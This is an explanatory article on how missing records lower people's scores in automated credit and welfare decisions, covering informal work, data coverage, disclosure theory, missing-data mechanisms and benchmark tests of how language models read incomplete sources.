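# When missing records become a penalty in automated scoring

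## What a missing record is, and whose records are missing

Automated scoring means using a statistical model to turn stored information about a person into a number, then using that number to make a decision about them. Banks score loan applicants, welfare agencies score households that ask for help, and employers score job seekers. Most of the information comes from records, which are stored entries about someone's economic life that the scoring system can read, such as a loan account, a payslip or a tax return. Many people have few records because they work for cash, rent a room without a lease, or look after relatives for no pay. The missing-record penalty is the drop in score that this gap can cause, even for people who have repaid their debts as reliably as anyone with a full file. In welfare, the error can go the other way, because a formula that predicts income from housing and possessions,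 like the one Kenya uses to set health-insurance premiums, can make a poor household look richer than it is.

### From records to a score

To build a credit score, a lender starts with its past borrowers and chooses a target, the outcome it wants to predict, such as whether a borrower falls three months behind on payments. It then gathers inputs, the facts it held about each borrower when they applied. The model is a formula that links the inputs to the target, and training adjusts the weights in the formula until its predictions fit what the past borrowers did. When someone new applies, the lender puts that person's inputs into the formula and compares the result with a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, mentions an American example in which a data science team selected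 borrowers for financing if their credit score was above 500.

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, a policy proposal for the Brookings Institution, Tucker (2025) points out that most debate about fair algorithms concerns training. Even a perfectly trained model needs data about the person it is scoring. Tucker compares this to a car's GPS in a tunnel, which still has its map but cannot give directions without knowing the car's position.

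An invented scorecard, far simpler than a real one, will illustrate the later definitions. Everyone starts with 420 points. The lender adds 40 for each loan repaid in the past year, up to three loans, and 50 for a steady income. It subtracts 90 for a default. The cut-off is 500. Where the lender finds no record, it leaves the score unchanged.

### Two workers over one year

Suppose a salaried clerk and a market trader live in the same city and handle their money equally well. Over a year, they might leave the following records.

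| | Salaried clerk | Market trader |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Payroll, tax office, social insurance fund, bank account | Cash takings, with a record only when a customer pays by phone or card |
| Rent | Bank transfer, which the credit bureau may never receive | Cash to the landlord, no receipt |
| Electricity | Account in the clerk's name, paid online | Share of a neighbour's bill, paid in cash |
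| Borrowing | One bank loan, reported to the credit bureau | Stock on credit from a wholesaler, a loan from a sister, a loan from a savings club |
| Saving | Bank account | Savings club, cash at home |

In *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, Pritadrajati (2026) draws the same contrast in welfare. Regular salaried work leaves fairly consistent records of wages, taxes and insurance contributions, while someone who sells food from home, works on a farm at harvest or helps in a family business without a wage may leave almost none.

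*The Global Findex Database 2025* (World Bank, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of about 145,000 adults in 141 economies. In low- and middle-income economies, only 45 percent of private-sector wage payments went into an account, so many wage earners have a thinner payment record than the clerk. Farmers are closer to the trader, as only about a quarter of people who sold agricultural goods received the money in an account. Forty-two percent of adults paid a merchant digitally, but only 24 percent did when China is excluded. Small merchants have reason to prefer cash, because if their suppliers want cash and their customers pay by phone, they have to close the shop, find an agent and pay a fee to withdraw the money before they can restock.

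Credit files also have gaps. Tucker notes that credit scores in the United States have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent. A landlord can report rent, but one reporting service charges the tenant $5 a month, the bureaus need not include the data, and lenders need not look at it. In its guidance on digital credit, the World Bank says that credit reporting systems often omit store credit, utility payments and small loans as well.

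All of this depends on coverage, meaning the people, periods and activities that a data source captures. Coverage varies widely from place to place. In Kenya, 71 percent of those who sold farm goods were paid digitally. The chief executive of one Nairobi start-up told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the best financial records in such markets are in text messages, because mobile money services like M-Pesa confirm each payment by text. A Kenyan trader may therefore have a year of business history on a phone. That history counts as a record only if the lender can get access to it, and the start-ups in the study relied on software that copies the messages from applicants' phones.

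### Four kinds of blank

A blank is a missing value in a field that the system uses, whatever the reason. Here is how four applicants might appear in a lender's column for loans repaid in the past year.

| Applicant | What happened | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never borrowed | (empty) |
| B | Repaid a loan from a sister, in cash | (empty) |
| C | Repaid a lender who filed the loan under an old phone number | (empty) |
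| D | Repaid a loan by phone, but refused to let the lender read the messages that prove it | (empty) |

Applicant A has a true zero because there was nothing to record. Applicant B made a repayment that nobody recorded. Applicant C has a record, but the lender has not matched it to them. Applicant D has a record but withheld it. All four cases look the same in the column, and some databases make matters worse by writing 0 into every empty cell, which removes any sign that data might be missing.

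The Findex survey gives a sense of how often an empty loan history hides a loan. In low- and middle-income economies 59 percent of adults borrowed in the year before the survey, but only 24 percent borrowed formally, that is, from a bank or similar institution, by credit card or through a mobile money account. That leaves 76 percent with no formal loan, and 35 of those 76 had borrowed somewhere else, chiefly from family or friends. So a lender who sees no formal loan for the past year and concludes that the applicant did not borrow will be wrong nearly half the time. (The survey did not ask whether people repaid, so the hidden loans include bad ones.)

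Failed matches are harder to count. To combine data about one person from several sources, a firm needs a stable key, such as a name or phone number, and Tucker argues that having one is itself a privilege. New immigrants, and survivors of domestic violence who live under another name, are among the people with complicated data trails. In Kenya, some borrowers change SIM cards to escape their debts, and they probably lose any good history tied to the old number along with the bad. Shared accounts probably have the same effect, since money that passes through a husband's account leaves a record in his name. Among adults without an account in Europe and Central Asia, women were 21 percentage points more likely than men to say that one reason was that a family member already had one.

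People can withhold data by never creating it, as well as by refusing permission. Some avoid credit cards and smartphones to leave no trail, and Tucker exempts them from the proposal, arguing that nobody should have to produce data they have chosen not to create. The exemption is reasonable but hard to apply, because D's and B's cells are both empty.

### Measuring the penalty

The missing-record penalty is how much worse off a person is under the score than if their actual conduct had been recorded. Where a higher score is better, it can be written as a subtraction:

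penalty = score with the person's conduct fully recorded − score the person received

On the invented scorecard, the clerk, with one repaid loan and a steady income, scores 420 + 40 + 50 = 510 and passes. The trader has repaid three loans and has an equally steady income, but the lender can see none of this, so the trader scores 420 and is refused. With a complete record, the trader would have scored 420 + 120 + 50 = 590. The penalty is 170 points, which here reverses both the decision and the ranking of the two applicants. If the cut-off had been 400, the trader would have passed anyway, though perhaps at a higher interest rate.

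Someone who has never borrowed has a true zero for borrowing rather than a missing record. With a recorded steady income, that person scores 470 and fails. This may feel just as unfair, but a complete record of their borrowing would add no points, so they face no missing-record penalty for borrowing unless the model scores an empty cell lower than a zero.

The comparison gets harder when the model has no input for the missing fact. The scorecard has none for rent, so adding twelve rent receipts to the trader's file would not change the score. The comparison would need the score from a model trained with rent data, which depends on how well rent predicts repayment in general. Tucker describes the gain in accuracy from compulsory rent reporting as unknown. Other systems return no score when data are missing. Tucker's earlier working paper, *Algorithmic exclusion*, introduced that term for people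 about whom an algorithm cannot make a prediction. For them the penalty is the difference between how the lender treats them without a score and how it would have treated them with the score their conduct had earned.

Three other complaints about scores resemble this one but describe different problems. The first is about a bad record. A clerk who defaults, and whose file shows it, loses 90 points, but none of that loss is a missing-record penalty because the conduct is on file. The second is about a wrong record. If the file shows a stranger's default, the remedy is to delete it, whereas the trader needs something added. One matching error can cause both problems, when a bureau files one person's loan under another's name. The third is about bias linked to a protected trait, which occurs when a model gives two people with the same complete records different scores because of their race or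 sex, or a proxy for either.

The last distinction is less clear in practice, because some groups have more missing records than others. Tucker cites census figures for 2023 in which Black households occupied 8 percent of owner-occupied American homes and 19 percent of rented ones. A score that counts mortgages and ignores rent will miss the housing payments of Black households more often, even if it doesn't use race as an input and applies the same weights to everyone. An audit that checks only the scores a system has issued will also overlook anyone who never received one.

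Blanks can also help people. If a person with a steady income has defaulted on a loan that no bureau knows about, the scorecard gives 470 where full records would give 380, so the penalty is minus 90. Some regulators create such blanks on purpose. By 2020 Kenya's credit bureaus had listed more than 2.6 million people for bad debts, about 15 percent of whom owed less than two US dollars. The central bank's digital credit rules now keep negative reports out of the bureaus when the amount due is 1,000 shillings (about $7.50) or less. South Africa is among the countries that limit how long a bureau may keep old credit information. Being absent from the data is safer still when a system is meant to exclude people. Tucker gives the example of the US government using housing data to look for undocumented people in public housing.

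However, lenders tend to leave out the records that would help borrowers. According to *Data for Inclusion* (2025), standard scoring often relies on data in which creditors record and share defaults but not timely repayments. A trader who borrows from such a lender can lose points for one missed payment and gain none for years of paying on time.

### How many people, and who they are

No official statistical series counts the people whose scores are worse because records are missing. The closest figures count people who are exposed to the problem because they work informally or have no account.

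Labour statisticians adopted a standard in 2023 that defines informal employment as work that labour law, taxation or social protection does not effectively cover, according to People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, which reports on an analysis by the International Labour Organization (ILO). Tax and social insurance are two of the main sources of a salaried worker's records, so figures on informal employment suggest whose records may be missing. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts informal employment at 57.9 percent of all employment in 2025, barely changed since 2015, and at nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries. The ILO expects 2.1 billion workers to hold informal jobs in 2026, according to a press text carried by eTrade for all. Lennon (2026), in *Global employment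 stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports rates of 51.1 percent for Latin America and the Caribbean and 3.6 percent for Northern, Southern and Western Europe.

The Findex survey found that 79 percent of the world's adults had an account with a bank, a similar institution or a mobile money provider in 2024, up from 74 percent in 2021. About 1.3 billion adults had none, and more than half of them lived in eight countries: Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan.

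Neither number directly measures how many people have missing records. An informal worker in Nairobi may have a detailed mobile money history. But 18 percent of account owners in low- and middle-income economies neither made nor received a digital payment in the year, so their accounts hold little that a model could use. Account ownership is nearly universal in rich countries, yet the United States still has millions of adults without a credit score.

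The two measures agree fairly well on who is most exposed. Of the adults without accounts, 55 percent are women, 52 percent live in the poorest 40 percent of households in their country, and 62 percent have no more than a primary education. Another overlapping group, 54 percent, are unemployed or outside the workforce, including people who care for relatives full time. Informal work falls disproportionately on women, young people, migrants and people with little schooling, according to UN DESA (2025), the UN's department for economic and social affairs. In most of the countries the ILO studied, nearly everyone who does unpaid work in a family business counts as informal. Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 report, gives the share in such work as 14.4 percent for women and 6.1 percent for men. In Kenya, Mwesigwa and colleagues found that most of the people whose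 credit information the bureaus do not capture come from groups such as young people and rural women.

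## When the absence of a record is evidence

A lender may know that the market trader deals in cash and still mark the trader down for having no credit file. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. People without records have worse outcomes on average.
2. A score should use whatever predicts the outcome.
3. So a blank should lower the score.

Sometimes this reasoning is sound. An airline that finds no entry for a job applicant in the national register of licensed pilots should not let that person fly. The register lists every licensed pilot in the country, so an applicant who isn't on it doesn't have a licence. No credit bureau holds a list of everyone who repays their debts, which makes the trader's empty file much harder to interpret.

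### Whether people without records do worse

Suppose 1,000 people without a credit file apply to a lender. Of these, 800 work for cash and have never borrowed from a bank. The other 200 have defaulted before, but the credit bureau had to delete their records after some years.

| | Applicants | Default rate | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash workers | 800 | 6% | 48 |
| Former defaulters | 200 | 30% | 60 |
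| Everyone without a file | 1,000 | 10.8% | 108 |

If the lender predicts a risk of 10.8 percent for all 1,000 and lends to them, about 108 will default, so the prediction will look accurate in any check that compares forecasts with results. But it is nearly double the real risk of the 800 cash workers, and the former defaulters' real risk is almost three times the estimate.

Bayes' rule shows how much the blank itself contributes. The rule starts with the odds that something is true and multiplies them by a ratio, namely how much more often the evidence turns up when the thing is true than when it is false. Say the lender has 10,000 applicants in all, 500 of whom have defaulted in the past. Of those 500, 200 have no file, or 40 percent. Of the other 9,500 applicants, 800 have no file, or 8.4 percent. A blank is therefore 4.75 times as common among former defaulters, and the odds that someone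 with a blank is a former defaulter are

(500 ÷ 9,500) × 4.75 = 1 to 4

A missing file raises the probability of a past default from 5 percent to 20 percent, so it is evidence here. If the same two default rates hold for the 9,000 applicants who have files, they default at 6.8 percent, well below the 10.8 percent for applicants without files.

Now move the lender to a city where far more people work for cash, and change nothing else.

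| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Former defaulters without a file | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Other applicants without a file | 800 of 9,500 | 5,000 of 9,500 |
| Default rate without a file | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Default rate with a file | 6.8% | 7.5% |

In the second city, a blank is weak evidence that someone will repay, because blanks are more common among people who have never defaulted. A lender that applied its penalty from the first city would lower scores it should slightly raise. Many lenders in poorer countries probably face conditions closer to the second city's, since the Findex survey found that most adults in those countries take no formal loan in a given year.

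The claim that people without records do worse can be true for one lender and false for another. Each lender would have to check it on its own applicants, which is difficult because it only sees repayments from the people it accepted.

### Whether a score should use whatever predicts

Few people think credit scores should use everything that predicts default. Many countries forbid lenders to use race or sex, however well either might predict it, and Kenya's central bank keeps the smallest bad debts out of credit bureau records, even though they presumably have some predictive value. In both cases, the authorities accepted less accurate scores for the sake of another aim.

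Even a lender that cares only about profit has reason not to stop at the blank. Suppose it lends $100 for a year at 12 percent interest and loses the whole $100 if the borrower defaults. On an average applicant without a file, it expects to earn

0.892 × $12 − 0.108 × $100 = −$0.10

and so it refuses all 1,000. On a cash worker it would have earned

0.94 × $12 − 0.06 × $100 = $5.28

Refusing the 800 cash workers costs the lender $4,224 in profit, so it would gain from any check that reliably distinguished the two groups for less than $4.22 per applicant. A lender that wanted to use whatever predicts repayment would look for such a check.

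An imperfect check helps reliable people who can pass it and hurts those who can't. Suppose the lender invites applicants to show phone records of a year of regular mobile money takings. Half the cash workers can do this, and so can a tenth of the former defaulters. Assume that, within each group, people with records are no safer than people without them. The lender then sees 420 applicants with records, who default at 7.1 percent, and 580 without, who default at 13.4 percent. The 400 cash workers with records now qualify for a loan. The other 400 are as reliable as before, but the lender's estimate of their risk has risen from 10.8 to 13.4 percent because other cash workers could show records.

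### From a worse average to a lower score

A blank need not always lower a score, even if people without records do worse and a score should use that fact. A model can give the blank the weight that the data support after accounting for all the other information it has about the person. That weight may be close to zero for an applicant who has already shown a year of takings, and it would be positive in the second city.

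It also does not follow that the lender may fill in the missing answer. In the first city, applicants without a file default at a rate of 10.8 percent, but that fact about the group does not show that any one applicant repaid no loans last year. The trader, for example, repaid three. A system can go from the group's default rate to a claim about one applicant without anyone deciding that it should, for instance when software stores an empty cell as a zero.

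Computer scientists have studied this second kind of inference since the 1970s. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) distinguished two ways to answer a question from a database. If a statement cannot be proved from the database, the closed-world reading treats it as false, while the open-world reading treats it as unknown.

One of Reiter's examples is a table for four teachers and three students. It lists four pairings, including the two teachers who teach student B. If someone searches the table for teachers who do not teach B, the closed-world reading gives the other two. The open-world reading gives nobody, because the table doesn't state that any particular teacher does not teach B. To answer such questions under the open-world reading, someone would have to enter the eight pairings that do not exist. In a large database, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so storing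 only the true ones and inferring the rest is far more practical. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller can safely conclude that the airline doesn't fly there.

Reiter wrote that this shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain", and thought that most applications met the condition. An airline meets it because it decides which flights exist. A credit bureau is less likely to meet it, because it depends on thousands of lenders to report their dealings with customers.

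The closed-world reading can also contradict itself. If a database records only that one of two people has some property, neither person can be proved to have it, so the closed-world reading concludes that neither does. A bureau would have this problem if it held a repaid loan under a name and birth date that two people share. Treating everything unproved as false would count the loan for neither person, even though one of them repaid it.

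The drawback of the open-world reading is that it almost never allows the answer "no". *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large fact databases, gives the example of a database with 500 Bob Dylan songs and 1,000 artists who covered them. Under this reading, the answer to whether Dylan wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu would have to be "maybe". A lender that followed the same rule could never conclude that an applicant has no mortgage.

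Most practical systems need something in between. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) describes a rule that treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry and makes no assumption if it is empty. Applied to loans, this rule would correctly leave the trader's history unknown. It would also assume that the clerk's one bank loan is the only loan the clerk has ever had, which may well be wrong. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) points out that such a general rule cannot mark specific parts of the data as complete or incomplete. A lender would want to do that because its bureau may cover bank loans fully, mobile loans partly and family loans not at all.

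### The condition for a justified "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) defines when a missing entry makes "no" the right answer to a question. The source must be complete for its own scope, and that scope must include all the people, dates and activities the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

The cases below apply the condition to a bureau that receives a record of every bank loan in the country and deletes each record after five years. In each case, the lender has searched under the correct identity and found nothing.

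| Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant owe us money? | The lender's own loan ledger | No |
| Has the applicant defaulted on a bank loan in the past five years? | Bureau | No |
| Has the applicant repaid any loan in the past year? | Bureau | Unknown, because it has no loans from family, shops or savings clubs |
| Has the applicant ever defaulted? | Bureau | Unknown, because it deletes old entries |

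The same empty file can support a "no" to one question but not to another. The third row shows the trader's problem, and the fourth shows the lender's worry about former defaulters. In both rows, the question covers more than the bureau's data does.

The lender in the first city may treat the history of a person with an empty file as "unknown" and still estimate a 20 percent chance that the person has defaulted before. But the condition rules out treating that person as someone who has defaulted, or as someone who has never repaid a loan.

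### Silence as bad news

Economists have a different argument for reading a blank as a bad sign, which applies when people could disclose information but don't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty.

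Every seller with anything in the box therefore reveals the full count. The seller with the most apples speaks up to avoid being mistaken for one with fewer. The seller with the next most then has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer responds to any gap with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to hide nothing.

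In lending, the argument is that a borrower with a good history would show it, so a borrower who shows nothing must have a bad one. This works reasonably well for a salaried clerk. If a lender asks for three months of payslips and the clerk refuses, the lender has some reason to worry, since the clerk certainly has them and can hand them over with almost no effort.

The argument's main assumption does not hold for the trader. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and a third party can check the label for free. The trader knows that the loan from the sister was repaid but has no document that a lender could verify. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom acknowledged leaving aside the case where the buyer cannot tell how much the seller has to report.

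Dye studied a version of that case in 1985. According to the summary in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling stops partway when the audience is unsure whether the other side has any information, because the audience can't tell withholding from ignorance. For borrowers, the equivalent uncertainty is whether they have any proof.

A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose borrowers' conduct, fully recorded, would earn them anything from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely, so that the average is 50. A share q of borrowers have a record they can show, and having one is unrelated to conduct. They show it if it would earn them more than silence does. The lender gives silent borrowers a score s equal to the true average of everyone who stays silent. The two conditions together give

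s = 100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

| Borrowers with a record to show | Average conduct of those who stay silent |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 (full unravelling) |
| 90% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 20% | 47 |

When everyone has a record, a borrower who doesn't show one should get the lowest score, as in the apple example. If only one borrower in ten lacks a record, the right score for those who show none rises to 24. If half lack one, it rises to 41, not far below the overall average. A lender that still gave them the lowest score would score them far too low.

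The table also shows that some penalty remains even when the lender reasons perfectly. Borrowers with no record average 50 points of good conduct in every row. If half of all borrowers have no record, they receive 41, losing 9 points on average because the lender can't tell them apart from people hiding bad records. Grubb (2011) argues in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* that hiding bad news works only to the extent that the audience believes the silent party may have had nothing to disclose. A lender that overestimates how many people have records will score those without them too low.

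Another innocent reason for silence is the burden of disclosure. According to the same 2026 summary, people keep news to themselves when it isn't good enough to justify that burden. For a Kenyan trader, the burden may be a loss of privacy, if the lender's software copies messages from the applicant's phone. Some traders with good histories will refuse on those terms, and some training methods try to keep the refusal from counting against them.

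Evidence suggests that people do not follow the theory closely even where its assumptions hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game with 324 participants. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the guesser earned more when it was more accurate. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 stayed silent. They earned more by doing so because guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Play reached the result the theory predicts only among participants who learned the true number after every round.

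This somewhat supports the lender's case, since it suggests that people tend to trust silence too much. But every player in the game held a number and everyone knew it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people interpret silence from someone who may have nothing to show.

### How language models read a blank

A language model that reads an applicant's papers has to work out from the wording what each document covers. Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test this skill. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs. Both items in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, none of which answers it, and they differ only in how much the source covers.

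In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title, and the evidence is a list of three titles without the phrase. In one version the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is "no". In the other it comes from a "highlights digest", so the answer is "unknown". A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets only one version of each pair right. To get both right, it has to distinguish a complete list from a partial one.

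Min and colleagues first tested three small models with a plain prompt that did not explain the rule. In cases where the correct answer was "unknown", the rate of unjustified "no" answers was 37.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0 percent for Gemma-4-12B. They then tried several other prompts, two of which appear here.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
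|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified "no", plain prompt | 37.2% | 40.8% | 76.0% |
| Unjustified "no", rule stated | 26.9% | 13.3% | 44.6% |
| Unjustified "no", rule stated, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% | 12.4% | 24.8% |
| Unjustified "unknown", plain prompt | 21.6% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Unjustified "unknown", rule stated, step-by-step reasoning | 4.4% | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Stating the rule helped all three models. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt often just replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" answers. For Qwen, that instruction cut the unjustified "no" answers from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised the unjustified "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

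Better prompts helped least when a source's incompleteness was only implied. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku got both members right in every pair that stated its coverage, but in only 15.1 percent of pairs where coverage had to be inferred from the type of source, as with the index and the digest. In those pairs, it usually treated both the complete source and the partial one as complete. Haiku showed the same weakness with lists of real conference papers. Under the same prompt, it correctly answered "unknown" for 98.1 percent of lists that were complete but too narrow for the question, and for only 27.8 percent of lists that left titles out.

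A bank printout headed "recent transactions" gives the same kind of hint as the highlights digest, so a model with this weakness could conclude that a rent payment missing from the printout was never made. This is an extrapolation, because CROWN-QA contains no credit, welfare or hiring files. Its main part is synthetic, and its real documents are conference proceedings and drug labels. It also tested no frontier models, so the error rates could be much lower for the strongest current models.

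A second test suggests that it helps to tell a model exactly what a source covers. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models small sets of facts and an explicit rule for reading gaps. When the prompt listed which kinds of fact were complete, four of the six never treated a gap in incomplete data as a "no". But three of those four got between 38 and 50 percent of the complete cases wrong, often by answering "unknown" when the data had settled the matter. When the same three had to choose an action, they asked for more information in over 20 percent of the cases that called for a refusal. In a welfare office, that would mean sending people to fetch papers that could not change the result.

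The fourth model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered nearly everything correctly, so a current model can do the task. But Belardinelli and colleagues generated their cases from templates and stated in each one what the sources covered. A bank or agency would have to write down what each of its own sources covers to give a model the same information.

### Group averages and a person's own conduct

A defender of the lender can point out that every score relies on group averages, and that a lender could not score anyone without them. The clerk's 510 points on the invented scorecard reflect how past borrowers with one repaid loan and a steady income behaved, and some of those borrowers defaulted. The 6 percent risk for cash workers is also an average, taken over 800 people who differ in many ways. This reply is correct, though incomplete, and it means that 10.8 percent is not unfair simply because it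 describes a group.

Critics object that a blank does not show what the person did. The clerk's file shows a repaid loan, while the trader's is empty because the landlord takes cash and the wholesaler reports to no bureau. The blanks for the 200 former defaulters do result from their own conduct, but the lender cannot tell which applicants they are.

Taken strictly, the objection would also stop lenders from asking about income, which depends on employers and luck as well as effort, and few people would forbid that. The objection is stronger when it concerns how the score responds to behaviour. The clerk's score rises by 40 points if the clerk repays another loan, but whether the trader repays three more loans to the savings club or stops repaying altogether, the file remains empty and the estimate stays at 10.8 percent. The trader could change this by borrowing from a lender that reports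 to the bureau, but such a lender may refuse because the file is empty.

The mistake also tends to repeat from bank to bank. When a bank misjudges someone because of a quirk in its own model, that person can try another bank. But if all the banks in a city buy their data from the same bureau, the 800 cash workers will have the same empty file at every bank.

For these reasons, the group average is a weaker basis for deciding about the trader than about the clerk, even when both averages are accurate. The lender in the first city can defend 10.8 percent as a first estimate, but it has a much weaker case for refusing all 1,000 applicants on that figure alone if it could tell the two groups apart for less than $4.22 per applicant.

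## How a model turns a blank into a worse score

A formula that adds up points cannot add an empty cell. Before a lender can score the market trader, someone has to choose a substitute for the missing value or let the software fill one in. Whether the substitute is a reasonable guess depends on why the value is missing.

### Why values go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by cause. The scheme goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examined when an analyst can safely ignore the process that produced the gaps.

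| Mechanism | The chance that a value is missing | Example from informal work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Is the same for everyone | A server failure wipes a random 2 percent of a mobile money company's payment histories |
| Missing at random | Depends only on facts the lender can see | Traders lack income records more often than shop assistants, but poor traders lack them no more often than prosperous ones |
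| Missing not at random | Depends on the missing value itself, even among people who look alike to the lender | Poor traders lack income records more often than prosperous ones, because fewer of them have a phone account |

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since nearly all the blanks may belong to one occupation. It means that once the lender has taken account of everything it can see, the blank says nothing more about the missing value. In symbols,

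P(blank | visible facts, missing value) = P(blank | visible facts)

If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the lender can ignore the incomplete files and lose only some data. If they are missing at random (MAR), it can use the takings of similar traders with records to estimate those of a trader without them. If they are missing not at random (MNAR), that estimate will usually be wrong, and more data of the same kind will not improve it. According to *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, most simple fixes work only under MCAR, which is often unrealistic. MCAR is especially unlikely in informal work, because people who work for cash tend to differ in occupation and income from people on a payroll.

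### Why the data cannot settle the cause

Suppose 500 traders apply to a lender that has monthly takings on file for 150 of them. Of those 150, 120 take $400 and 30 take $200. That field is blank for the other 350. Two quite different populations would produce this file.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who take $400 | 400, of whom 30% have records | 250, of whom 48% have records |
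| Traders who take $200 | 100, of whom 30% have records | 250, of whom 12% have records |
| What the lender sees | 120 at $400, 30 at $200, 350 blanks | 120 at $400, 30 at $200, 350 blanks |
| True average of those with blanks | $360 | $274 |

A lender that fills the blanks with $360, the average of the recorded values, will be right in one population and 31 percent too high in the other. It cannot determine which population it has by analyzing its own file.

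Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the problem is general. Any model in which the hidden values affect who has a blank has two parts once it is fitted to data. One part describes the visible values and the pattern of blanks, which the data can contradict. The other describes the hidden values, which the data cannot check. An analyst can replace this second part with what "missing at random" would imply, and the model will fit the visible data exactly as well while giving different predictions for the hidden values. Evidence that data are missing not at random therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the model.

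Tests can still rule out some explanations. A test that Little proposed in 1988 can reject "completely at random". *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that data can also refute one version of "missing at random" if at least two inputs have blanks. For example, a lender could compare traders with and without rent records, using only those whose takings are on record. That version of the assumption is false if the two groups have different takings but look alike in every other recorded respect. Matching takings would not prove the assumption true.

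The lender therefore needs information from outside the file. It could send someone to visit 50 of the 350 traders with blanks and count their takings, which would be enough to distinguish an average of $360 from one of $274. If that costs too much, it can run the score under both assumptions and see how many decisions change.

### Dropping the incomplete rows

Many analysts delete every row that has a blank. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) examines what this does to Adult, a set of 48,842 American census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

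In the Adult dataset, 3,620 rows (7.4 percent) have a blank for type of employer, occupation or native country. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these values were missing completely at random. Most people with no recorded type of employer also have no occupation listed, which suggests the same people skipped both questions. The next table gives the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share earning more than $50,000.

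| | All rows | Rows with a blank | Complete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 19.5 | 11.2 | 19.9 |
| White people minus everyone else | 10.1 | 3.6 | 10.4 |

The people with blanks clearly differ from the rest. Deleting them makes American incomes look slightly more unequal between the sexes and between races than in the full data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the incomplete rows "fairer". That may be too generous, because the gaps between groups would also be small if hardly anyone in those rows earned over $50,000.

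The gaps were smaller among the incomplete rows in all six comparisons, two in each of three datasets. Besides Adult, the datasets covered criminal defendants in Florida and passengers on the *Titanic*. Decision trees trained on Adult were 85.04 percent accurate with all rows and 85.02 percent accurate with complete rows only. Across six kinds of model, filling blanks with a simple method generally gave better accuracy than deleting the incomplete rows.

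The Adult dataset loses few rows when incomplete ones are deleted, so it probably understates the effect of deletion on data about informal workers. Suppose the lender with 500 traders also has 500 shop assistants, 450 of whom have income records. If it deletes incomplete rows, the share of traders in its data falls from a half to a quarter, and the remaining traders may be the more prosperous ones.

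Fairness checks can also leave out people with missing records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed four software libraries for measuring bias. Two deleted rows with blanks, one deleted whole columns, and one expected users to have cleaned the data already. An auditor using a library that deletes rows could remove most of the traders from the data and still report that a model treats traders fairly.

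A lender can delete incomplete records from its training data, but when someone with a blank in their record applies for a loan, the lender still has to fill the blank, pass the application to a member of staff, or return no score.

### One trader, several scores

A new invented scorecard shows how much the choice matters. It has a single input, the number of months in the past five years in which the applicant paid on time:

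score = 500 + 2 × on-time months − 40 if the value is missing

The 40-point deduction applies only in a system that uses a missing indicator, a yes-or-no input that marks whether a value is absent. The maximum is 60 months and the cut-off is 580. The trader paid a wholesaler on time in all 60 months, but none of those payments is on record. Applicants with records average 45 on-time months.

| Treatment of the blank | Calculation | Score | Penalty | Decision |
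|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the conduct is on record | 500 + 120 | 620 | 0 | Accept |
| Zero fill | 500 + 0 | 500 | 120 | Refuse |
| Average fill | 500 + 90 | 590 | 30 | Accept |
| Average fill plus indicator | 500 + 90 − 40 | 550 | 70 | Refuse |
| Drop the row | None | None | Depends on how the lender treats people without scores | Depends |

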